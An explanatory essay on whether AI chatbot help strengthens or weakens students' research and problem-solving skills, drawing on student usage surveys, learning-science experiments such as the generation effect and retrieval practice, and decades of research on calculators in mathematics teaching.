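# Does AI Assistance Build or Erode Students' Research and Problem-Solving Skills?

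## The question and how it can be tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in fluent prose, summarise documents, draft essays and work through mathematics step by step. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about three years most students in many countries were using it or a similar chatbot for schoolwork. The question is whether this help leaves students better or worse at finding things out and solving problems on their own.

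School authorities have had to act before anyone could answer this question. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block that May. The city banned AI tools for elementary and middle school students for the school year that began in 2026, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

### The worry and the hope

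The worry is that students will outsource their homework, letting AI produce the answer or the text and skipping the work that the task is meant to exercise. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War, for example, wants students to practise searching, reading and arguing. A student who outsources the essay may even get a higher mark, so nobody notices the missed practice. The next year's course then requires a skill that the student never formed, which makes outsourcing more tempting. A student who cannot do the task will also find it harder to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

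Many people believe AI is already eroding students' skills. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, spent a year on a "premortem" of AI in education, with hundreds of interviews and a review of more than 400 studies. One teacher told its researchers that students "can't solve problems" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Brookings concluded that the risks currently overshadow the benefits, though it called the damage "fixable", according to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objected that Brookings had not systematically weighed its evidence. Surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, found that the share of high school students concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 55% to 65% between February and December 2025 (Education Week, 2026). RAND's Heather Schwartz cautioned that students'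 belief that AI harms them does not prove that it does.

The hope is that AI can do what a good private tutor does, which is to see where a student is stuck and respond to that. A teacher with thirty students can rarely do this. A chatbot can explain the same step a fifth time, in simpler words, late at night, to a student whose family could never pay for lessons. A student who would have abandoned a difficult source can ask what a phrase means and read on. She can also ask why a search found nothing useful, or ask for objections to her argument before she hands it in. On this view, AI lets students do more searching, reading and reasoning because fewer of them give up, and the weakest students have the most to gain. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which compared American teenagers' views of AI and people at various jobs, teaching a skill was the only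 job for which more of them favoured AI (about a third, against a quarter who favoured people).

Both arguments can be right, since they describe different behaviour and often different tools. An ordinary chatbot offers on-demand help, meaning the student can get a full answer at any moment. A guided tutor is an AI system designed to give hints, questions or timed feedback instead. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*, the *Digital Education Outlook 2026* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found better results for education tools built on research about learning than for general-purpose chatbots. Evidence about a guided tutor is therefore weak evidence about a student using ChatGPT alone, and vice versa.

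### What the two skills consist of

"Research" here means using sources to answer a question. Suppose the question is whether rent control makes housing cheaper. The student has to frame it (cheaper for whom, and over how many years?), then search for material, read it, judge how far to trust a landlords' association or a tenants' union, and combine conflicting sources into an answer.

Problem solving has its own parts, which a textbook exercise can illustrate. If one tap fills a tank in three hours and another fills it in six, how long do both take together? The student must first represent the problem, here as rates of 1/3 and 1/6 of a tank per hour. She then chooses a method, adding the rates, and carries it out. Since 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the tank fills in two hours. Then she checks her answer. A student who averaged the two times would get four and a half hours, and checking would show that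 this is wrong, because both taps together cannot take longer than the faster tap alone. The last part is persistence, which means continuing to work at a hard problem instead of skipping it or giving up.

Breaking these skills into parts matters because AI can take over one part and leave the rest to the student. A student who asks AI which method to use and then does the algebra herself practises algebra but not choosing a method. A study that tests only algebra would miss this gap, just as a closed-book exam is a poor test of whether students can search for information.

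### How many students use AI, and for what

At university, use is close to universal. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025. Some 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 53% in the 2024 survey. The uses they reported line up closely with the parts of research:

| Use of AI in preparing assessed work | Share of UK undergraduates |
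|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% |
| Summarising a relevant article | 49% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | 39% |
| Searching the internet | 36% |
| Putting AI text directly into the work | 12% |

Only the use in the last row is outright outsourcing, and it has grown from 3% in 2024. Summaries are harder to classify, because a student may use one to decide which article to read closely or as a substitute for that reading.

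In the United States, 57% of college students use AI in their coursework at least weekly and about one in five use it daily, according to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 American college students that September and found, like the British survey, that 61% use AI to explain difficult concepts. Only 11% said they used it to find answers to problem sets, but 49% thought their peers did. Students may be overestimating their peers' use or underreporting their own, and we cannot tell which from a survey.

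School figures vary more, mostly because the surveys ask different questions. McClain and colleagues, who surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025, found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and that 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with such help. About four in ten or more had used them to research a topic or to solve mathematics problems. RAND asked about homework and found that the share of students using AI for it rose from 30% to 46% in middle schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools between May and December 2025, as K-12 Dive reported. Zimmermann, in *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*, asked 1,017 American teenagers more directly about getting answers from AI. Of those who used AI, 63% had used it to get an answer to their schoolwork and 77% had used it for help without direct answers, such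 as brainstorming or checking, so many had done both.

The figures with the broadest coverage come from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took in 2025. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that, on average across OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire. The most common use was the general one, "to help me learn", followed in order by preliminary research on a new topic, drafting written assignments and summarising set texts.

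### One student's homework and exam

Suppose Lena, a sixteen-year-old, has ten quadratic equations for homework. She gets nine right with a chatbot open. Three weeks later, in an exam without it, she gets four out of ten similar equations right.

The nine measures her performance, meaning how well she does a task now with whatever help is at hand. Learning is a lasting change in what she can do. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, make the same distinction and illustrate it with a student who crams the night before a test, scores well and later cannot recall or apply the material. Performance and learning can even move in opposite directions. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve later recall. Cognitive offloading, the use of an outside aid to reduce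 the mental work a task demands, makes practice easier, and whether it reduces learning depends on which work the student offloads.

Lena's exam is an unassisted test, meaning a test taken without AI to measure what she can do alone. It is also a delayed test, because it comes three weeks after she studied and so measures what she has retained. To interpret her score of four, she needs an earlier unassisted score. If she could solve seven such equations alone last spring, she has suffered skill loss, the decline of an ability once held. If she could already solve four before the lessons began, she has gained nothing from them, which is called non-acquisition, the failure to form an ability in the first place. If she could solve only one, she has learned something with the chatbot's help, though perhaps less than she would have learned without it.

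The public argument treats these cases as one. "Erosion" suggests loss, but a fourteen-year-old meeting algebra for the first time has little skill in it to lose, and the likelier harm is that she will never learn it. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, sets out the evidence each claim requires: a later test to show that something lasted, an earlier score to show growth, and a suitable comparison to show that AI was the cause.

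### What a good test needs

The first requirement is a test that students take without AI, and its design must specify which other resources they can use. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a framework for testing what people retain after checking facts with AI, Trattner (2026) points out that a test with ordinary web search and a test with no resources measure different abilities. A mathematics test can exclude all resources, but a research test should allow sources. The questions should also be new to the students, or the test may only measure whether they remember the chatbot's answers.

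Second, the study needs to test participants after a delay. A test five minutes after practice is affected by whatever is still fresh in their minds and any annoyance at losing the tool. In a withdrawal experiment, some participants practise with AI, then researchers remove it and test everyone alone. This can show an immediate effect, but showing that the effect lasts requires a second test days or weeks later.

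Studies also need a suitable comparison group. Average reading scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, with a particularly steep drop after 2022. But most of those ten years passed before ChatGPT existed, and researchers cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes using the average alone. Comparing students who use AI with students who do not is little better, because students choose whether to use it, and the OECD found that frequent users tend to come from more advantaged homes. Researchers can best address this by assigning students to AI or no AI at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before the study starts.

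Random assignment still leaves open what the other group did instead, and reports of experiments often pass over this quickly. Here is an invented trial with three groups of students, all tested without AI before the trial and again three weeks after it:

| Group | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Practised alone, then saw corrected answers | 44 | 61 |
| Practised with a chatbot | 44 | 55 |
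| Did unrelated work | 44 | 45 |

The chatbot group learned more than the students who did unrelated work and less than those who practised alone. Nobody lost any skill. Trattner points out that, in general, scoring below a group that practised unaided shows that unaided practice was the better use of the time, not that anyone's skill declined. Scoring below a group that did not practise at all would be more alarming, but showing a loss of skill would still require a score from before the trial.

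### Effect sizes

Studies use different tests, so researchers put their results on a common scale. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. Suppose the SD in the invented trial is 20 points:

- chatbot against practising alone: (55 − 61) / 20 = −0.3 SD
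- chatbot against unrelated work: (55 − 45) / 20 = +0.5 SD

The average chatbot user would rank at about the 38th percentile of the students who practised alone (−0.3 SD) and at about the 69th percentile of those who did unrelated work (+0.5 SD). Correct calculations from one trial could therefore lead to a headline that AI harms learning or one that AI helps, depending on the comparison group.

An effect of 0.3 SD is fairly big on a broad school test. The OECD treats 20 PISA points as roughly a year of schooling, and PISA's designers originally set one SD at 100 points, so a year is about 0.2 SD. Effects of 0.3 SD are much easier to produce on a short quiz about the lesson just finished. The effect size also depends on how much the students' scores vary. A six-point gap is 0.3 SD when the SD is 20 points, but among students of similar ability the SD might be 12 points, which would make the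 same gap 0.5 SD.

### How long anyone could have watched

No study of general chatbots can yet follow students for much more than four years, because the public has had the tools only since late 2022. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How AI shaped learning for Wisconsin's class of 2026 graduates* notes that the class of 2026 was the first to have them throughout four years of college. A study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, cited by Trattner, had 30 months of records. Heavy use is more recent. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that only 26% of American teenagers told Pew in 2024 that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. Nobody knows how well children who were six when ChatGPT appeared, and are now about ten, will read, search or solve problems at eighteen.

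## What research on learning predicts

Psychologists studied how help affects learning for decades before chatbots existed. Their experiments suggest what to look for in students who use ChatGPT, though they cannot settle what it does to them. A chatbot changes several things that researchers had varied one at a time, such as who produces the answer, whether the student has to recall anything, and how soon she finds out about a mistake. Some findings suggest that AI will harm learning, and others suggest that it will help.

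### Producing an answer instead of reading it

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave psychology students in Toronto a stack of 100 cards. Some students saw a word, the first letter of a second word, and a rule linking the two. For example, given "rapid – f" and the rule "synonym", they had to come up with "fast". The others read the complete pair, "rapid – fast". Both groups said the same pairs aloud, once each. On a recognition test immediately afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them.

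Psychologists call this the generation effect, and it has held up well. *The generation effect* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2007) found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations across 86 studies, and *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) later analysed 310 experiments. *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) reports that both reviews found a larger benefit on tests more than a day after study than on immediate tests (0.64 against 0.41 standard deviations in the first review, 1.34 against 0.68 in the second).

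Word pairs are very different from coursework, so Schindler and Richter pooled experiments that used whole texts. Some participants had to fill in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order, while others read the intact text. The first group learned 0.41 standard deviations more, and extra time on the task did not explain the difference. However, results varied across studies, and reconstructing someone else's paragraph is much easier than writing an essay.

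One of the Toronto experiments tested recognition of both words on each card. Producing the second word helped students recognise that word but not the first, which they had only read. If coursework is similar, a student who gets her outline from AI and writes the paragraphs herself will learn about writing paragraphs but not much about outlining. In the first Toronto experiment, students typically got only about 6% of the words wrong, and the researchers left those words out of the scores. The experiment therefore shows the value of producing an answer when students are able to, but provides little evidence about students who cannot start a problem.

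### Recalling instead of rereading

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, asked 180 undergraduates to learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters. Each student had four periods, which she spent either reading the passage or writing down all she could remember of it, with no feedback. The researchers then tested half of the students after five minutes and the other half after a week:

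| What students did in the four periods | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% |

Students in the top row read the passage about 14 times, against 3.4 times for those in the bottom row, but remembered far less of it a week later. They had also been the most confident that they would remember it. Recalling material from memory is called retrieval practice. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Shanks, Don and colleagues, 2023) cites reviews that found a benefit of 0.50 SD over rereading in laboratory studies, and a benefit of the same size for quizzes in real classrooms.

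A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis for the third time is doing something close to rereading, and will probably feel that she knows it. But many students mostly reread before AI, too. In one survey that Shanks and colleagues describe, 55% of university students named rereading as their most frequent way of studying, and 1% named practising recall. Students who mostly reread may lose little when a chatbot's summary replaces another pass through their notes. Homework problems are different because they force a student to recall a method, so she stands to lose more when AI solves them. A student can also ask the chatbot to quiz her, which adds retrieval practice.

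Roediger and Karpicke's table illustrates the desirable difficulties that the psychologist Robert Bjork described, since the harder practice led to worse results after five minutes but better results after a week. Spreading study over several days and mixing different kinds of problems are other examples. But many difficulties are not desirable. Schindler and Richter describe a framework in which a difficulty helps only if it prompts thinking that is relevant to the learning and that the learner would not have done anyway. A bad scan of an article about rent control makes the article harder to read without teaching the student any more about rent control, so the student loses nothing if AI cleans it up.

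### Handing over the mental work

Cognitive offloading, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it, is much older than computers. A shopper with a list will do better than one who relies on memory, but she has less reason to memorise what she needs. Using a list is therefore sensible unless she loses it. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the research on these tradeoffs in 2016, years before students had chatbots.

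For a student, though, the mental work is usually the point of the task. Yan and colleagues accept that offloading part of a task can free working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They worry more about students who also offload judging their own work, for example by having AI check a draft against the marking criteria. A student who does this every time gets a better draft but no practice at judging one.

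### When help improves learning

The case for help starts with the limits of working memory. In the late 1980s John Sweller, an educational psychologist, developed cognitive load theory from studies of people solving problems. He noticed that beginners tend to work backwards from the goal, repeatedly looking for a step that narrows the gap between where they are and where they want to be. This takes up so much working memory that they may have little left to notice the general method.

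Experiments have repeatedly found that beginners learn more from studying worked examples, which are full solutions with their steps, than from solving the equivalent problems unaided. For example, a student might be asked how long two taps take to fill a tank together if one takes three hours alone and the other takes six. If she has never seen such a problem, she might add the times, then average them, then try something else. Even if she eventually stumbles on the answer, two hours, she may not remember how she got there. A worked example shows her that the trick is to turn times into rates, so she can concentrate on why that works. A chatbot can produce a worked example for almost any school problem, but the student has to study it rather than just copy it into her homework.

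Immediate feedback should help as well. Suppose Lena makes the same sign error in all ten of her quadratic equations on Monday and gets them back on Thursday. She has practised the error ten times. A chatbot could point it out after the first equation. (It could also be wrong, in which case she might practise the chatbot's error instead.)

Good tutors also adjust their help as they teach, which educators call scaffolding. They give a learner enough support to do a task slightly beyond her ability, and gradually withdraw it as she improves. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, who watched tutors teach young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to make the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking for a repeat, which Wood and Middleton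 called "disastrous". An ordinary chatbot tends to show the whole solution, as those three tutors did, unless the student asks for something else. It also isn't set up to withdraw its help gradually, though designers can build this into a guided tutor.

### How much help is best

The two bodies of research seem to conflict, since one supports making students produce answers themselves and the other supports showing them the answers. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software for mathematics, called this the assistance dilemma in 2007. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a student with too little help may flounder and waste time, while one with too much may stop engaging and form no lasting memories. The best amount of help depends on what the student is meant to learn and how much of it she already knows.

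Methods that help beginners can become useless or harmful as learners improve, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. For a student in her first week of quadratics, a full solution is probably the most useful thing a chatbot can offer. Once she can solve seven out of ten problems herself, a full solution mostly takes away practice she is ready for. The right amount of help can therefore change for one student within a few weeks.

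This theory is hard to refute because almost any result fits it if we can decide afterwards that the help was too much or too little. Koedinger and Aleven treated the right balance as an open problem. The theory also assumes that someone is choosing the amount of help well. With on-demand help the student chooses, often late at night before a deadline, and the confidence of the rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's study suggests that students are poor judges of what they will remember.

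### Time spent and learning per hour

So far the question has been how much a student learns from a given stretch of work. AI also changes how long she works. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, separate these two "margins". The first is time, and the second is how much the student learns in a fixed amount of it. In the simplest version,

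learning = minutes of study × learning per minute.

Suppose that a student without AI studies for 60 minutes and learns one point's worth of material per minute. The other figures below are invented too:

| Situation | Minutes | Points per minute | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 1.0 | 60 |
| AI explains, student stops a little early | 45 | 1.2 | 54 |
| AI explains, student stops very early | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |
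| AI explains, then 15 minutes of practice alone | 45 + 15 | 1.2, then 1.0 | 69 |
| AI does much of the thinking, no time saved | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |

In the second and third rows, the student learns 20% more per minute with AI but still learns less overall than she would have without it. At that rate, she has to study for 60 / 1.2 = 50 minutes to match an hour without AI. If she stops after 20 minutes, AI would have to triple her learning per minute. Even a 20% improvement may be optimistic. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a review in which structured tutoring by humans raised test scores by 0.29 SD.

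The formula assumes that the student learns the same amount every minute, but she learns more in some minutes than in others. She might spend 20 of the 60 minutes finding a document and formatting references, which teach her nothing, and the other 40 reading and arguing, which teach her 1.5 points per minute, for the same total of 60 points. If AI does the finding and formatting, she finishes in 40 minutes and still learns 60 points. If AI instead does 20 minutes of the reading and arguing, she also finishes in 40 minutes but learns only 30 points. Because AI saves her 20 minutes in both cases, a survey of time saved would not show this difference in learning.

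Contractor and Reyes also model why a student might cut her effort. In their model, she divides it between research (reading and searching) and writing, and learns from both. An AI tutor makes research more rewarding, so she does more of it. But if AI writes the essay, her own work no longer improves what she hands in, so she puts less effort into both research and writing. She delegates the essay when the AI's version is good enough compared with her own, and the more she values the knowledge, the better the AI's version has to be. A better chatbot therefore encourages research by explaining things better, but also discourages effort by writing essays that more students will be happy to submit.

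The researchers gave all students in their experiment the same 35 minutes, so it mainly measures learning per minute. They warn that a gain under those conditions does not mean that AI raises learning overall, since students doing ordinary coursework can stop when they like.

### Whether small effects grow

A student who never learned to factorise will struggle with quadratic equations, and later with any calculus that relies on them. If what she learns each term depends on what she already knows, small differences will compound. Suppose two students start at 100 points, and one improves by 10% each term and the other by 8%. After six terms they are at about 177 and 159, a gap of 18 points. If they had gained a fixed 10 and 8 points each term, the gap would be 12.

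Gains compound in the same way. A student who finally understands factorising with a chatbot's help can follow the lessons that build on it.

Direct evidence for compounding is thin. The closest is an experiment by Szpunar and colleagues, described by Shanks and colleagues, in which undergraduates watched a statistics lecture in four segments. After each of the first three, one group answered questions on the key concepts and another restudied them. Both groups then watched the fourth segment and took a test on it. The group that had answered questions scored 89% and the group that had restudied scored 65%, so earlier practice had improved the learning of new material. But the experiment covered only one lecture, and the questions may simply have kept the students alert. Over several years, teachers also go back over what a class has missed, and later courses repeat parts of earlier ones,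 both of which would shrink a gap. I would not assume that a small loss in one term turns into a large one by graduation.

### Does offloading free the mind for higher thinking?

Optimists often argue that if AI does the routine work, students can spend their effort on judgment and creativity. People made a similar argument for calculators. Cognitive load theory gives this reasoning some support, because a student who is not struggling with arithmetic has more working memory left for the structure of a problem.

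Higher thinking draws on stored knowledge. Working memory holds only a few items, but a familiar idea counts as one item, however complicated it is. A student who knows how supply and demand work can read two conflicting studies of rent control and ask why they differ. A student who has to look up each term will struggle to keep both studies in mind, and a chatbot that defines the terms instantly only partly solves this problem.

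An experiment by Karpicke and Blunt, again described by Shanks and colleagues, supports the reply. One group of students studied a science text and drew a diagram of how its concepts were connected. Another group spent the same total time reading the text and recalling it. A week later the recall group did better, including on questions that required inferences, even though recall seems a more routine activity than making connections.

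Which side is right seems to depend on whether the student already has the routine skill. An undergraduate who can do long division loses little by leaving it to a machine, while a nine-year-old who does the same may never learn it. The optimists' argument also requires students to use the freed capacity for something harder, and Yan and colleagues point out that a lighter mental load does not by itself make anyone think more deeply.

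### Predictions to check

If the research above carries over to AI, studies of students should find the following:

- Finished answers do more harm than hints. Students who practise with finished answers should score lower on unassisted tests than students who practise alone, and students who get hints should do about as well as those who practise alone, or better.
- The harm from finished answers is greater on delayed tests than on immediate ones. A gap that disappears after a week probably had a temporary cause.
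- Students do worst on the parts of the task that AI did for them, such as choosing a method.
- Students who relied on AI overestimate what they can do alone.
- Full explanations help beginners more than advanced students, provided that the beginners study them and do not just copy.
- AI looks better in experiments that fix the study time than in ordinary homework, where the biggest losses should be among students who cut their time the most.
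- If skills compound, differences between otherwise similar students who use AI well and badly widen from term to term.

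## The record of calculators in mathematics teaching

Pocket calculators became cheap in the mid-1970s, and for decades afterwards teachers, parents and mathematicians argued about whether children who used them would still learn arithmetic. People now cite that argument when they discuss chatbots. It also prompted well over a hundred experiments, many of which had pupils take tests without calculators, so the results offer an early check on the theory's predictions.

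### What people predicted and what schools did

Early opponents warned that children would not know how to count once their calculator batteries went dead, Pendleton reported. John Saxon, who sold back-to-basics mathematics textbooks, told the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* that young children would see the calculator as "a magic box" and resist the tedious work that builds a sense of number. He accepted calculators in high school. In April 1986 he led a protest outside the conference of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, where some signs read "Turn off until upper grades", according to Mathematical Mysteries' *History*.

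Some supporters were just as confident. Richard Anderson, president of the Mathematical Association of America, predicted that paper long division would probably be "as dead as a dodo bird" (Education Week, *New Technology To Render Long Division Dead as a Dodo Bird*, 1982). Others made a more careful argument about time. David Pagni, an education professor in California, told the Los Angeles Times that a class might spend six weeks of a year on one operation, and that cutting back long division could free four of them for logic or statistics. Optimists now make the same argument about AI, that it frees time for higher-level thinking.

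Schools were slow to adopt calculators. The NCTM encouraged their use in classrooms in 1974, but by 1982 fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and 36% of high school teachers let students use them in mathematics lessons, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000). The larger change came in 1989, when the NCTM published standards that gave less weight to paper computation. By 2000 all but two American states had modelled their own standards on them, according to *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004). Mathematicians and parents objected. The NCTM's revised standards of 2000 asked for fluent whole-number computation by the end of fifth grade, and long division remained in the curriculum.

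In England the argument was largely about exams. Mycroft-Smith's *The calculator in maths curriculum* quotes a 1982 government report, which found that teachers often took a ban on calculators in an exam to mean that pupils could not use them at any point in the course. Examiners later barred calculators from one of the two national mathematics papers for 11-year-olds, according to The Independent's *Examiners limit calculator use in school maths tests*. Tes' *Pupils plus calculators equal big nothing* reports that examiners were amazed when most 11-year-olds used pencil and paper instead of calculators on a special calculator paper. The government then banned calculators from the tests for that age group from 2014, while pupils continued to use them heavily in exams at sixteen, according to Full Fact's *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?*. Singapore, meanwhile, was bringing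 calculators back for older primary pupils, according to Tes' *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn*.

### Reviews of the experiments

Roberts reviewed 34 early studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980). Typically, one or more classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons, other classes did not, and researchers tested both before and after. Many of the first studies were poor. Marilyn Suydam, who ran a calculator information centre at Ohio State University, reviewed 24 in 1976 and found small samples and short treatments. According to Ellington, by 1982 she had 75 studies of calculators in ordinary lessons and judged 79% favourable. She counted a study as favourable even if the calculator group only did as well as the other group. A small study will often find no clear difference even if calculators do a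 little harm, so the 79% figure was weaker evidence than it sounded.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart improved on it by averaging the effect sizes. Their 1986 article grew out of a dissertation, Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which drew 529 effects on achievement and attitude from 79 research reports. Ellington repeated the exercise with later studies, and her 2003 article covered 54 of them. Both reviews separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, set out the results side by side. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number favours the pupils taught with calculators:

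| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, no calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Computation, calculator in the test | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The first row shows how pupils performed on tests without calculators. In the earlier review, the average pupil taught with calculators would rank at about the 55th percentile of those taught without them, and in the later review there was practically no difference. The second row shows how much better pupils performed when they could use calculators. Going by Ellington's figures alone, calculators raised performance in computation by 0.41 SD but did not improve learning, though different studies contributed to the two averages. The better performance did not come with weaker skills. The problem-solving results modestly support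 the idea that calculators free pupils for harder work.

Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where calculator use lowered scores on unassisted tests by an average of 0.15 SD across seven studies. One explanation is that many of these children were still learning to multiply and divide larger numbers, and the calculator replaced practice they needed. The psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz reached a compatible conclusion in a later study of elementary arithmetic. According to Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008), they found that children should first learn to work out answers themselves, after which calculators are fine "even for basic multiplication facts".

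The exception could also be due to chance. A researcher who makes ten independent comparisons where no real effect exists has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold, and Hembree and Dessart made many comparisons. The exception did not reappear in later reviews. Brian Smith, who pooled 24 studies in 1997, found no significant effect in grades 4 to 6, and Ellington found that calculators neither helped nor hindered the paper arithmetic of average pupils up to grade 8. The reviews also differ on which pupils benefit. On unassisted tests, Hembree found benefits for average pupils but none for weak ones, whereas Ellington found benefits for weak pupils in every grade.

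Most of these studies tested pupils immediately after the teaching ended. Hodgen and colleagues judged that too few used delayed tests to support any conclusion about what pupils retained. We therefore cannot tell from these studies whether the harm from skipped practice appears only later, as the research on retrieval would suggest.

Most of the pupils had also learned some arithmetic by hand before the experiments began. Hembree's studies mostly covered grades 3 to 9, with very few in the first years of school, and his conclusions concern calculators used alongside traditional instruction. They help answer whether a calculator weakens or slows a skill that a school is still teaching, but not what happens to a child who has had a calculator from the start and never learns the skill.

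### Longer and larger studies

The Calculator-Aware Number project in England, which gave primary pupils unrestricted access to calculators, is the closest thing to a test of early calculator use. In a follow-up published in 1998, Kenneth Ruthven compared pupils who had used calculators throughout primary school with pupils from other schools. According to Hodgen and colleagues, the project pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it, and used mental methods more and calculators less.

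However, the project schools had also changed how they taught arithmetic. Their teachers explicitly taught pupils to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into parts, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. Teachers in the other schools emphasised written methods and daily "quickfire" mental questions. Ruthven was therefore comparing two ways of teaching arithmetic, and his result shows that early access to calculators can work in a course designed around it. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) noted that the long-term benefits of early calculator use are not always clear.

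Comparisons between countries suggest that age matters. Jeremy Hodgen analysed TIMSS 2007, an international mathematics test, and found that countries with unrestricted calculator use scored lower than others in Year 5 (ages nine and ten), but in Year 9 they scored higher than countries that banned calculators. These countries also differ in many other ways. In the American national tests of 2009, fourth-graders who said they never used a calculator in class tests averaged 242 points, against 208 for those who always did, according to The Nation's Report Card's *Classroom Context*. Differences between the pupils probably explain more of this gap than calculators do, since teachers may give calculators to pupils who are already struggling.

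Tom Loveless, then at Brookings, looked for a national decline in arithmetic skills. His *Trends in Math* (Loveless, 2003) grouped arithmetic questions that the national tests had kept unchanged into ten skill areas. Eight of the ten showed better results in the 1980s than in the 1990s, and most areas fell in the 1990s, after the NCTM had played down computation. The Southeast Missourian's *Report says US students' math skills are lacking* quoted a spokesman for the board that oversees the tests, who called the analysis "selective and distorted" because it left out percentage questions on which 13-year-olds had improved. Loveless described his findings as only suggestive. Even if the decline was real, it would not show that calculators caused it, because the new standards had also changed what teachers taught, and arithmetic scores had risen during the 1980s, when calculators were already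 spreading.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Supporters of calculators often assumed that pupils would check the display against a rough estimate. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested this assumption in three experiments with 482 American undergraduates. The students solved problems with an on-screen calculator that gave many of them wrong answers to certain problems. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or overrode the display with the correct answer.

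In the first experiment, the errors were 15%, so 1,994 − 1,942 came out as 60 instead of 52. Of the students who used the calculator, 21% showed suspicion on that problem and 7% on a division problem. In the second experiment, the researchers added 120% to the correct answers, and suspicion rose to 61% on the subtraction but only 15% on the division. When the calculator showed 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9, about a quarter of those using it showed suspicion, although half of 0.9 must be less than 0.9.

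Word problems helped students notice the calculator's errors when the errors were large, probably because an answer of 114 is easier to doubt when it is a grandmother's age than when it is only a number. In the third experiment, the researchers offered top scorers a chance to win gift cards. Scores on the other mathematics questions were higher than before, but students were no more suspicious of the calculator. Students who were better at mathematics used the calculator about as often as weaker students but were more likely to notice its errors.

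The results suggest that people need some of the skill they hand over to a machine in order to supervise it, and that telling them to try harder does not make up for lacking that skill. The results do not show that calculators made the students careless, because the experiments had no comparison group that had grown up without calculators. Trusting the display is also usually reasonable, since real calculators hardly ever make mistakes.

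### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The College Board, which runs the American SAT exam, has likened the alarm about ChatGPT to the "Great Calculator Panic of the 1980s and '90s". The comparison is reasonably strong. People had similar fears about calculators, experiments mostly failed to confirm them, and schools adopted calculators while still teaching arithmetic. If the comparison holds, teachers will again change what they assign and test, and students will move on to harder work.

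The biggest difference between calculators and chatbots is how much of the work the student hands over. If a problem asks how long two taps take to fill a tank together, a student with a calculator still has to decide to add the rates. If she averages the times instead, the calculator will compute the average correctly, but her solution will be wrong. Given only the text of the exercise, a chatbot can choose the method, carry it out and write the explanation.

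Graphing calculators, which featured in 22 of Ellington's 54 studies, narrow the difference between calculators and AI somewhat, but a student still has to work out which function to enter. The near-zero effect on unassisted computation therefore comes from pupils who kept practising the other parts of problem solving, and we cannot assume the same result for students who hand the whole problem to AI. In a Turkish high school trial, students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it than classmates who had never had it.

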